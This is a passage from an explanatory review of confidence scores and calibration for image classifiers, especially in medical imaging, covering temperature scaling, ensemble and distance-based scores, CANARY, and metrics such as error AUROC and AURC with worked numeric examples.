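Temperature scaling is the most common way to repair calibration after training. It divides all of a network's logits by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the predicted class's softmax score and one below 1 raises it, but the predicted class stays the same. Developers usually choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the true classes on held-out images.

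Bernhardt and colleagues write that temperature scaling does not affect error detection and changes only where the threshold should lie. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) also claims that it cannot change how pixels rank by confidence. This is correct for a single network with two classes. The softmax score is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the predicted class's logit minus the other's and T is the temperature. The score rises with d at any temperature, so changing T does not reorder the predictions.

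With three classes the claim can fail:

| Image | Logits | Softmax score at T = 1 | Softmax score at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, −10 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| B | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.909 |

In image A, one class scores close to the predicted class, while in image B, two classes score further below it. Lowering the temperature shrinks the influence of the lower-scoring classes faster than that of the close one, so below about T = 0.72 the classifier is more confident in its prediction for image B than for image A. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar four-class example in which the order of three images changes at temperatures of both 0.3 and 3.

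Even with two classes, the guarantee applies only to a single network. Albzour and Lam (2026) point out in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* that rescaling several networks separately and then averaging their probabilities may change the combined output.

Temperature scaling usually has a small effect on the error AUROC of real networks, and can raise or lower it. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers in 2023 and found that it improved the error AUROC of most. The networks that benefited tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, which means they had been underconfident, while those with a temperature above 1 more often got worse. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports declines of 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points in all six of its tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Even when the temperature was fitted on the test images,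 which no hospital could do, the gain was at most 0.24 points. In Rabanser and Papernot's later tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE of three types of network but left their ability to rank mistakes largely unchanged.

Other recalibration methods can do more harm. Histogram binning replaces every score in a range, say from 0.8 to 0.9, with a single value, so the images in that range become tied. Rabanser and Papernot cite tests by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which binning and methods that adjust each class's logits separately consistently lowered the error AUROC.

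### Tuning a score to find mistakes

Since the temperature can affect the ranking, developers could choose it to improve the ranking. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, did this for 84 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 held-out images for tuning and 45,000 for testing. They chose the temperature that minimised AURC, the average error rate among accepted cases as the threshold varies, rather than the one that maximised likelihood. They also tried subtracting the mean from an image's logits, dividing them by a measure of their overall size, and using the largest result as the confidence score.

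They report a normalised AURC, on which 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network with notoriously poor confidence scores, improved greatly:

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Softmax score, temperature tuned for likelihood | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Softmax score, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.20 | 0.18 |
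| Largest normalised logit | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Before tuning, no threshold could bring EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate below 5%. After tuning, it could reach a 2% error rate while accepting 55% of images. Of the 84 networks, 58 improved noticeably, but VGG16, an older and less accurate network, gained nothing from any method.

Cattelan and Silva's results pointed to underconfidence as the cause of the poor rankings, rather than overconfidence, as they had suspected. Networks with very high softmax scores tended to rank their mistakes well, while the networks that tuning could improve had more moderate scores. Tuning for likelihood gave the best calibration but only small gains in ranking. Among the methods that still produced probabilities, the one that ranked mistakes best did little for calibration and sometimes made it worse.

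Many medical classifiers have only two classes. For these, changing the temperature cannot improve the ranking, and the normalised logit is useless because it gives every image the same score. If the two logits differ by d, subtracting their mean leaves d/2 and −d/2, and dividing by their norm removes d. A five-grade retinopathy classifier has more room for improvement, though probably less than a network with a thousand classes.

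### Training for better calibration

Developers can also change how they train the network. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* compared ordinary training with four methods meant to improve calibration and two meant to improve OOD detection. It used three types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three training runs each, and took the softmax score as the confidence score. These are the error AUROCs for one type, ResNet110:

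| Training method | What it changes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 90.1% | 84.9% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images and their labels | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Label smoothing | Sets the target for the true class slightly below 1 | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| Focal loss | Gives easy examples less weight | 90.7% | 84.6% |
| Lp norm | Adds a penalty to the training objective | 88.2% | 82.1% |
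| LogitNorm (for OOD detection) | Normalises the logits during training | 88.8% | 79.6% |
| Outlier exposure (for OOD detection) | Adds sample outliers to the training | 90.0% | 83.8% |

Across the three types of network and both datasets, the calibration methods gave a lower error AUROC than ordinary training in 35 of 36 comparisons, though some differences were too small to matter. The methods did improve calibration. On CIFAR-100, focal loss cut ECE from 15.0% to 5.7% for ResNet110 and from 8.0% to 1.4% for DenseNet, but neither network became better at ranking its mistakes below its correct predictions.

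These differences could partly come from the retrained networks making different mistakes. But that can't easily explain the result for label smoothing on CIFAR-10, where ResNet110's accuracy hardly changed (93.9% instead of 94.3%) but its AURC more than doubled. The evidence against mixup is weaker, because on CIFAR-100 it slightly lowered the AURC of two of the three networks, even though their error AUROC also fell a little.

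The paper's explanation is that these methods improve calibration by lowering confidence on all images. This brings an overconfident network's average confidence closer to its accuracy, but correct predictions lose some of the high confidence that had distinguished them from wrong ones. Label smoothing, for instance, gives easy and hard training images the same target, which discourages the network from being more confident about the easy ones.

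Calibration can improve without making mistakes harder to detect. The same paper also reports results for training methods designed to find flat minima, which are parameter settings where small changes hardly affect the network's performance. Combining two such methods reduced ResNet110's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 3.8% to 0.5% and raised its error AUROC from 90.1% to 94.1%. On CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 15.0% to 2.3% and the error AUROC rose from 84.9% to 87.4%.

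Later tests have found that calibration and ranking sometimes improve together and sometimes don't. Rabanser and Papernot averaged the predictions of five separately trained networks on CIFAR-100, which improved both. Albzour and Lam averaged two networks that sorted images of cervical cells into normal and abnormal. Compared with the better single network, the pair had about half the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, 0.0022 instead of 0.0045) but a higher expected calibration error (ECE, 0.034 instead of 0.025). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

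The pair could also accept 72.8% of the images before its first mistake, compared with 18.3% for the single network. This measure is fragile because it depends entirely on where the most confident mistake ranks, and the dataset has only 917 images. The pair's lower AURC is better evidence because it appeared in all five cross-validation folds. However, when every answer was accepted, the pair missed 14 abnormal cells and the single network missed 10.

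### What calibration is good for

A calibrated confidence score can be read as a risk of error. If a hospital accepts 1,000 answers with an average confidence of 97%, it can estimate, before anyone checks a diagnosis, that about 30 are wrong. Galil and colleagues note that some tasks don't allow a model to abstain and need a trustworthy probability for every case.

Calibration also lets a hospital set a threshold based on the risk it will accept. If the hospital considers an accepted mistake 20 times as bad as a referral, then under Chow's rule it should refer every case with more than a 5% risk of error, which means accepting only scores of at least 0.95. With Bernhardt and colleagues' Model 1, this threshold accepts 5% of cases, of which 2.5% are wrong. With Model 2, it accepts half of all cases, and a quarter of those are wrong. Setting Model 2's threshold at 0.995 would select the same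 cases as Model 1, but the hospital would need labelled images to find that out.

Poor calibration is often easy to repair. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of networks for medical images, found that rescaling the networks' outputs cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 54–77% in six tests. In a test on retinal photographs, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.034. Rescaling barely changed the networks' ability to distinguish between the classes.

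This repair most helps clinicians who see the scores, because they have to weigh the classifier's answer against a patient's symptoms and history. A clinician who saw a score of 0.95 from Model 2 would reasonably expect a 5% chance of error, but the real chance is 50%.

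## How are the uncertainty scores computed?

A confidence score can come from the classifier's output, from disagreement among several versions of the classifier, from the image's position relative to the training images, or from a second network trained to recognise mistakes. Each approach produces one number per prediction, to which a hospital can apply a threshold. The approaches differ in what they measure and how much extra computing they need.

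### Scores from a single output

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a skin lesion a probability of 0.6 for mole, 0.3 for melanoma and 0.1 for basal cell carcinoma. It reports a mole, with a softmax score of 0.6. If these were the true probabilities, the risk of error would be 40%, and under Chow's rule no other score could rank the predictions better. But they are the network's estimates, so another score may do better.

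Entropy takes the probabilities of all the classes into account:

H = −sum over classes of p(c) ln p(c)

Entropy is an uncertainty score. For this photograph, it is H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.898 nats, where a nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With three classes, it is highest when all three are equally likely, at ln 3, or 1.099 nats.

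DOCTOR, which Granese and colleagues proposed in 2021, also uses the whole output. Bernhardt and colleagues give its formula as

D = (1 − g) / g, where g = sum over classes of p(c)²

Here g = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so D = 0.54/0.46 = 1.17. g is the chance that two labels drawn at random using the classifier's probabilities match, and D is the odds that they don't. D is higher when the probabilities are spread more evenly.

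The three scores can disagree about which prediction is safer:

| Output | Softmax score | Entropy (nats) | DOCTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.898 | 1.17 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.950 | 1.27 |
| 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.98 |

The last prediction is the least certain by softmax score. It is the most certain by entropy and DOCTOR, because the classifier gives one class zero probability. If the probabilities are accurate, the softmax score is right, since the last prediction has a 45% risk of error and the others 40%. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are across the classes, which is not quite the same as how likely the reported answer is to be wrong. With only two classes, all three scores rank predictions the same way as long as the classifier reports the more probable class, because they then depend only on the larger probability.

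The maximum logit is the largest raw output of the network's final layer, before softmax is applied. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same softmax score as logits of 12, 11 and 10, which is 0.67, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The maximum logit, however, rises from 2 to 12. Supporters of this score argue that softmax discards information about the size of an image's features, which helps to detect unseen classes. But an image with logits of 12 and 11.9 has a high maximum logit even though the classifier gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities.

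Jaeger and colleagues found this pattern in 2022 with a network trained on CIFAR-10. The maximum logit separated the network's correct answers from photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, with an AUROC of 97.6%, compared with 95.8% for the softmax score. It was worse than the softmax score at separating correct answers from ordinary mistakes, with an AUROC of 92.6% compared with 93.7%.

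### Scores from several versions of the classifier

Training produces one set of parameters, but many other sets would fit the training images about as well. If networks with these other parameters also classify a new lesion as a mole, the training data probably determine that answer. If they disagree, the answer depends partly on which parameters training happened to produce, and it is more likely to be wrong. Several methods therefore average the probabilities from some of these networks and compute the softmax score or the entropy of the average.

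The most direct method is a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained separately, typically from different random starting points. Bernhardt and colleagues used three networks per ensemble, which triples the computation needed for training and for each new image. But ensembles often make fewer mistakes. On small CT images of abdominal organs, accuracy rose from 90.2% for single networks to 92.1% for ensembles.

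Monte Carlo dropout gets multiple predictions for the same image from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network repeatedly, with different units switched off each time. *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging (Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues, 2026), describes this as a practical approximation to Bayesian inference, which would average the predictions from all plausible parameter settings, weighting each by its probability given the training data.

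The network needs dropout layers but no second round of training. The extra computation comes at test time, because every sample requires another pass through the network. Bernhardt and colleagues used ten passes per image and saw no notable improvement with more, while Jaeger and colleagues used 50.

The Laplace approximation estimates how far a trained network's parameters could move before the network fitted the training images noticeably worse. It measures how sharply the training objective curves around the final parameters and uses this to define a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over parameters. The distribution is narrower in directions where the objective curves more sharply, because the training data constrain the parameters more tightly there.

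Computing the curvature for every pair of parameters is impractical in a network with millions of parameters, so Bernhardt and colleagues applied the method only to the last layer and approximated the curvature there. According to their comparison, the method requires no change to training and doesn't slow predictions.

SWAG also uses a Gaussian distribution, but builds it from the path the parameters take during training. The average of the parameter values along the path becomes the centre of the distribution, and their spread sets its width. Developers then draw several networks from the distribution and average their outputs. Bernhardt and colleagues drew ten. SWAG needs its own training schedule, which they had to tune for each dataset.

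All these methods rely on alternative predictions disagreeing when the answer is wrong. If every network in an ensemble has learned from the same photographs to classify a certain kind of early melanoma as a mole, averaging their outputs will not lower the confidence in that wrong answer.

Averaging predictions can change the predicted class as well as the score, which makes the scores harder to compare. Some earlier studies compared Monte Carlo dropout with the softmax score of a network trained without dropout, so any difference might have come from the training rather than the scoring method. Bernhardt and colleagues trained all their networks with dropout and left it on at test time only for the Monte Carlo score.

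### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

Having several outputs makes it possible to separate disagreement between networks from doubt within each one. Here are the outputs of an invented two-network ensemble:

| | Mole | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.639 |
| Network 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.943 |
| Average output | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.898 |

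The entropy of the average output, 0.898, is the total. The average of the two networks' own entropies is (0.639 + 0.943)/2 = 0.791, which researchers call the expected entropy. The difference of 0.107 is the mutual information, and it measures how much the networks disagree:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

0.898 = 0.791 + 0.107

If both networks had given 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total entropy would still be 0.898, but all of it would be expected entropy and the mutual information would be zero. The softmax score of the averaged prediction is 0.6 in both cases.

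Researchers usually link expected entropy to aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information to epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues proved that minimising errors requires both kinds of uncertainty, so mutual information alone predicts mistakes poorly.

The two measures also probably do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. If they did, mutual information should be better at flagging unseen classes and expected entropy better at flagging ordinary mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues tested this in 2022 with Monte Carlo dropout. Expected entropy was generally better on ordinary test images, as predicted, but mutual information had no corresponding advantage when the images changed. When they added unseen animal classes to a test on wildlife camera photographs, mutual information had an error AUROC of 76.9%, compared with 86.8% for expected entropy. The entropy measures were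 also not generally better than the softmax score of the averaged output.

### Distances from the training images

The features in a network's second-to-last layer can be treated as an image's coordinates in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training tends to bring images of the same class together in this space, so the classes of the training images near a new image are evidence about its class.

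TrustScore is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image outside the predicted class, divided by the distance to the nearest training image in that class. If the classifier predicts a mole, and the nearest training mole is 2 units away and the nearest lesion of another kind is 6 units away, the score is 3. If the distances were swapped, the score would be 0.33, and the nearest training image would belong to a class other than the predicted one.

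TrustScore works with any trained network, but it requires storing the features of the training images and searching them for every new image. It also needs the classes to form separate groups. Bernhardt and colleagues found that it did badly on datasets whose classes overlapped.

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual training images with a summary of each class:

distance² = (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)

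Here φ is the list of the new image's features, μ is the centre of a class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the training features spread in each direction. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4. An image that differs from the centre by 2 units in only the first feature has a distance of 2, but one that differs by 2 units in only the second has a distance of 0.5, because the second feature varies more. The uncertainty score is the distance to the nearest class centre.

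Like other density-based OOD scores, this distance can make a lesion halfway between the mole and melanoma centres look familiar. TrustScore would be close to 1 for such a lesion, which warns that the classification may be wrong.

Jaeger and colleagues found the same trade-off in tests on photographs of house numbers. The Mahalanobis distance was better than the softmax score at detecting digits held out of the training data, with an AUROC of 97.3% compared with 93.8%. It was worse at detecting mistakes on digits included in the training data, with an AUROC of 86.4% compared with 90.2% for the softmax score.

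Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) replaces the classifier's softmax output with a comparison between the image's features and a central point for each class. Developers train the network with this comparison in place. The confidence score is the closeness of the features to the nearest central point. DUQ needs only one pass through the network, so it takes little compute to run.

DUQ can be difficult to train, though. Bernhardt and colleagues could not find settings that gave competitive accuracy on two of their six datasets. On breast ultrasound images, DUQ classified 56.1% correctly, compared with 74.0% for the ordinary network.

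### Learning to predict the true-class probability

ConfidNet trains a second network to estimate the true-class probability, which is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. Developers can look up this value for every training image because they know the correct diagnosis. When the classifier outputs 0.6 for mole, 0.3 for melanoma and 0.1 for basal cell carcinoma, the true-class probability is 0.6 if the lesion is a mole, 0.3 if it is a melanoma and 0.1 if it is a carcinoma. The softmax score is 0.6 in all three cases.

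The true-class probability would be an excellent confidence score if anyone could know it in advance. If it is above 0.5, no other class can have a higher probability, so the prediction must be right. If it is below one divided by the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the prediction must be wrong. Between these two values, the prediction can be right or wrong. For example, with three classes, an output of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 is right if the first class is correct, and the true-class probability is 0.4. An output of 0.55, 0.45 and 0 is wrong if the second class is correct, and the true-class probability is 0.45.

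In the clinic the true class is unknown, so ConfidNet uses the image's features to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to that class. The classifier stays the same, and each new image takes one extra pass through the smaller network. The quality of the estimate depends on how many informative mistakes the classifier makes on the training images, because if it gets nearly all of them right, ConfidNet has few low probabilities to learn from.

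In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, ConfidNet's performance varied a lot between datasets. Its error AUROC was 88.9% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the softmax score's 87.4%, but only 70.8% on the wildlife photographs, where the softmax score reached 89.1%. They also tested two other methods that learn a confidence score during training, and those methods' results did not carry over to more complex datasets either.

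### What each score requires

Bernhardt and colleagues compared the technical requirements of nine scores. The table below also includes entropy, the maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance.

| Score | Changes to the classifier's training | Extra fitting afterwards | Extra computing per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, entropy, DOCTOR, maximum logit | None | None | Almost none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Needs dropout layers | None | One pass per sample, often 10 to 50 |
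| Deep ensemble | Train several networks | None | One pass per network |
| Laplace | None | Estimate the curvature | Little |
| SWAG | Special schedule, higher cost | None | One pass per sampled network |
| TrustScore | None | Store the training features | Search for nearest neighbours |
| Mahalanobis distance | None | Compute class centres and covariance | One distance per class |
| DUQ | Special output and training | None | Little |
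| ConfidNet | None | Train a second network | One pass through the second network |

The first column matters most to a hospital that buys a finished classifier. The hospital can't use a deep ensemble, SWAG or DUQ unless the manufacturer trained the system that way. TrustScore, Laplace, the Mahalanobis distance and ConfidNet can be added later, but only by someone with access to the network's features or parameters and to suitable labelled images. If the software outputs only probabilities, the hospital can use only the softmax score, entropy and DOCTOR.

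On medical images, Bernhardt and colleagues found no score that consistently detected mistakes better than the softmax score, so the extra computation that some methods need is hard to justify.

### When the reported class is not the most probable one

Even the softmax score is easy to compute wrongly. Many two-class medical classifiers set the threshold for predicting disease well below 0.5 to miss fewer patients. The predicted class can then have a probability below 0.5, in which case the highest softmax probability belongs to the other class.

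Suppose the decision threshold is 0.2:

| Probability of disease | Reported class | Probability of reported class | Larger probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Healthy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 0.30 | Disease | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.70 | Disease | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.611 |

The classifier reported disease for the patient with a 0.30 probability of disease, so the correct confidence score is 0.30. A program that takes the larger probability gives 0.70, which is the probability that the patient is healthy. Entropy and DOCTOR have the same flaw, because each gives the same score for probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70.

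Bernhardt and colleagues had this problem when classifying pneumonia on chest X-rays and sight-threatening retinopathy. For both tasks, they set the decision threshold to give a 20% false positive rate on validation images. They left the entropy score out of the comparison because the threshold was no longer 0.5.

When confidence is the probability of the reported class, a decision threshold of 0.2 for disease gives every "healthy" report a confidence above 0.8. If the hospital refers all cases with a confidence below 0.7, it refers many of the positive reports and none of the negative ones, so every patient whose disease the classifier missed is sent home. Using one referral threshold for all reports would be reasonable if all errors were equally bad, but a hospital that lowers its decision threshold presumably does so because missed disease is worse. It would need a separate referral threshold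 for negative reports.

### How rounding can erase the ranking

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a softmax score very close to 1 may be rounded to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens once the gap between the logits exceeds about 8 for 16-bit numbers, 17 for 32-bit numbers and 37 for 64-bit numbers. At the ordinary 32-bit precision, predictions with gaps of 18 and 30 therefore have the same score, even though the second is much more certain.

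Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space and the softmax score became much worse at ranking mistakes. When they returned to 32 bits, they found that rounding was still doing damage. The effect was largest for a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. These were its results on CIFAR-10:

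| Precision | Share of scores affected by rounding | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92% | 69.30% |
| 32-bit | 82% | 85.85% |
| 64-bit | 2% | 94.90% |

The network and its answers were the same in each row. The network classified 98.76% of the images correctly, and at 32 bits any mistake with a score of exactly 1 was tied with most of the right answers. An older type of network, which was less accurate and less confident, had an error AUROC of 93.73% at both 32 and 64 bits.

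Numerical precision can affect results on medical images too. On microscope images from CAMELYON, a pathology dataset, the vision transformer's error AUROC was 88.59% at 16 bits and 96.42% at both 32 and 64 bits. The standard 32-bit setting was enough here, but a hospital that archived its logits at 16 bits to save space might wrongly conclude that its confidence score was poor.

The problem also casts doubt on some published comparisons. A new score that reached 90% on CIFAR-10 would appear to beat the vision transformer's softmax score computed at 32 bits, but it would be worse than a correctly computed softmax score. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before applying softmax, or first dividing them by a temperature to shrink the gaps between them. Converting to 64 bits seems safer, because changing the temperature can reorder predictions when there are more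 than two classes.

### Adding a distance to the softmax score

Distances alone are mostly worse than the softmax score, but they could still add information it lacks. Shin and Kim (2026) looked for a distance that adds such information in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, and named the resulting method CANARY.

They start from the fact that the softmax score reduces all of an image's features to a single number. One of their networks, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, has 768 features. For any given image, the softmax score rises fastest in one direction in this 768-dimensional space, the direction of the gradient. A small step in any of the 767 directions at right angles to the gradient leaves the score unchanged to first order, just as walking along a contour line on a hillside keeps you at the same height. Two images could therefore differ a lot in their features and still have the same softmax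 score.

This does not show that the other 767 directions contain anything useful. Any smooth single-number score, including CANARY's, does not respond to changes at right angles to its gradient. The gradient also points in a different direction for each image. As Shin and Kim acknowledge, the argument only shows that a useful addition has to respond to changes that the softmax score does not. Experiments are needed to find out which changes those are.

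Several ways of measuring distance were tested on ViT-B/16. Used alone, distances performed much better when they compared an image with training images of its predicted class instead of all training images, raising error AUROC by an average of 5.6 percentage points. Combining the distances with the softmax score shrank this advantage to about 0.2 points. The proposed explanation is that the classifier's last layer already uses the directions that separate the classes, so a distance along those directions mostly repeats information in the softmax score.

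CANARY therefore tries to measure what is left over:

1. Developers take the features of the training images that the network classified correctly. They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most, and remove the top 512. For ViT-B/16 this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
2. For a new image, CANARY computes the residual and measures its distance to the 100th-nearest residual among training images of the predicted class. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that class.
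3. It converts both this distance and the softmax score into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images for comparison. The result is two numbers between 0 and 1, s_r for the residual and s_m for the softmax score, which are low when the image looks unusual or uncertain.
4. It combines them as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, with a weight w that developers choose on ordinary validation images.

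Suppose w is 0.8 and two images both have an s_m of 0.40. If the first has a typical residual, with an s_r of 0.50, its combined score is −0.87. If the second has a very unusual residual, with an s_r of 0.02, its combined score is −1.52. The images would tie on the softmax score alone, but CANARY refers the second image before the first. In the main tests, w ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so the softmax score always had more weight than the residual score.

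Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, including blurred and noisy photographs, drawings and deliberately difficult images. CANARY matched or improved on the softmax score in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and dataset, measured by excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the lowest value that a classifier with the same accuracy could achieve. It did so in 379 combinations when measured by error AUROC, and its largest drop below the softmax score was 0.02 percentage points. TrustScore, the most similar earlier method, matched or beat the softmax score in only 17 combinations by error AUROC.

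CANARY is reliable, then, but the gains are often tiny:

| Network | Softmax score, error AUROC | CANARY, error AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37% | 85.45% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.89% | 84.01% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31% | 85.76% |
| Swin-B | 82.98% | 83.77% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18% | 84.06% |

The gain tended to be larger when the softmax score was weaker. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. The version with the better softmax score gained 0.08 points, and the other gained 0.42. Developers could therefore measure how well the softmax score performs on ordinary validation images to estimate whether CANARY is worth adding. CANARY also needs little storage and computing time. The stored residuals for ImageNet took up about 0.6 gigabytes, and scoring one image took about 50 millionths of a second on a consumer graphics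 card.

On Swin-B, where CANARY gained 0.8 points, Shin and Kim found that removing 512 directions instead of none changed the result by less than 0.1 points. They argue that the repeated information doesn't affect the combination anyway. If so, the removal mainly saves storage, and most of the benefit comes from comparing the image with its predicted class and giving that comparison a small weight.

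None of these were medical images, and Shin and Kim list medical imaging as future work. Their 385 settings also test performance on images that differ from the training data, whereas most of a hospital's images may resemble that data. The method could also be hard to apply to medical datasets, because finding a 100th-nearest neighbour requires at least 100 correctly classified training images in every class, and rare diseases may not have that many.

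CANARY also can't detect a confident mistake on an image that is typical of the wrong class, because the image's residual isn't unusual. An early melanoma that looks just like an ordinary mole to both the network and a doctor would get a high softmax score and a normal distance, so the hospital would accept the wrong answer.

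## How is a score's ability to find mistakes measured?

Suppose the skin classifier labels ten photographs and the hospital ranks the answers from most to least confident. Specialists find the answers at ranks 4, 8 and 10 were wrong. A perfect confidence score would have put the three mistakes at ranks 8, 9 and 10, so this ranking is decent but flawed. Researchers have several ways to measure a ranking's quality as a single number, and the choice can change which of two confidence scores rates better.

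### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

Error AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer ranks higher. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The mistake at rank 4 has three right answers above it, the one at rank 8 has six, and the one at rank 10 has all seven. The right answer therefore ranks higher in 16 of the 21 pairs, which gives an error AUROC of about 0.76.

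A hospital uses only one threshold at a time, so Bernhardt and colleagues also report the share of mistakes missed at a 20% false-alarm rate, meaning that 20% of right answers are referred. With seven right answers, the hospital can refer only one of them without exceeding 20%, so it accepts everything down to rank 7. It therefore misses the mistake at rank 4, which is one of the three mistakes, or 33%.

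Papers usually call this measure "FPR at 80% TPR" (false positive rate at 80% true positive rate). The name is confusing in medicine, where a false positive is normally a healthy person told they are ill. Here the "positives" are correct predictions, so a false positive is a wrong prediction that the system accepts, which could be a missed cancer.

Some papers instead report average precision, often treating mistakes as the positives. Its value depends heavily on how many mistakes the classifier makes. Jaeger and colleagues point out that it typically peaks at the start of training, when the classifier still makes many mistakes.

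### The risk-coverage curve

A different family of measures follows what happens as the hospital accepts more cases. In the table below, the hospital accepts only the most confident answer, then the top two, and so on:

| Coverage | Newest answer | Mistakes accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Accepted mistakes as a share of all ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
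| 20% | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | Wrong | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 50% | Right | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 60% | Right | 1 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 70% | Right | 1 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 80% | Wrong | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 90% | Right | 2 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| 100% | Wrong | 3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

The fourth column is the selective risk, and plotting it against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The average of the column's ten values is the area under this curve (AURC), which is 0.153 here. The last column is the generalised risk, and its average, 0.11, is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Lower values are better for both.

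Even a perfect score can't bring the AURC to zero, because the hospital eventually accepts the mistakes too. With the three mistakes in the last three places, the AURC would be 0.065. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) subtracts this minimum to get the excess AURC, which is 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088 for the ten photographs. For a large test set with error rate r, the minimum is approximately

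r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

### Should a more accurate classifier score better?

Bernhardt and colleagues avoid risk-coverage curves because the curves depend on the classifier's accuracy as well as the quality of the ranking. An ensemble usually makes fewer mistakes than a single network, so its curve may be lower even if it is no better at recognising its mistakes. Even a classifier with random confidence scores has an expected AURC of only 0.05 if its error rate is 5%. That is a third of the value for the ten photographs, although random scores cannot separate mistakes from correct predictions.

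Jaeger and colleagues' worry about added easy mistakes points the other way. Suppose a new method retrains the classifier and leaves the ranking of the ten photographs unchanged, but the classifier now also gets the one at rank 9 wrong:

| Measure | Mistakes at 4, 8 and 10 | Mistakes at 4, 8, 9 and 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error AUROC | 0.76 | 0.88 | Better |
| Mistakes missed at 20% false alarms | 33% | 25% | Better |
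| Excess AURC | 0.088 | 0.062 | Better |
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.174 | Worse |
| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.13 | Worse |

The new method's only change is that it misdiagnoses one more patient. Error AUROC improves because the extra mistake is easy to detect, and excess AURC improves because the best achievable AURC is now worse. Only AURC and AUGRC get worse because of the extra mistake.

Something similar happened with ConfidNet, the second network that learns to predict the true-class probability. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a higher error AUROC than the softmax score averaged over Monte Carlo dropout samples. But Monte Carlo dropout made the classifier more accurate, which outweighed the difference in ranking. Jaeger and colleagues judged Monte Carlo dropout the better system because it had a lower AURC on CIFAR-100, 0.0670 compared with 0.0727 for ConfidNet.

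Both objections are correct, but they matter in different situations. Error AUROC is a fair comparison when every score ranks the answers of the same classifier, because the number of mistakes is fixed and no method can gain by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. If the methods change the classifier, error AUROC can't show which system makes fewer silent failures.

Excess AURC removes only part of the effect of accuracy, as Cattelan and Silva note. Random confidence scores are equally useless whether a classifier gets 30% or 5% of images wrong, but on a large test set their excess AURC is about 0.25 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

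Cattelan and Silva's normalised AURC fixes this by dividing the excess AURC by the excess that random scores would have. For the ten photographs, this is 0.088 / (0.300 − 0.065), or 0.38. But the extra mistake at rank 9 still improves the result, lowering it to 0.21.

### The objection to AURC

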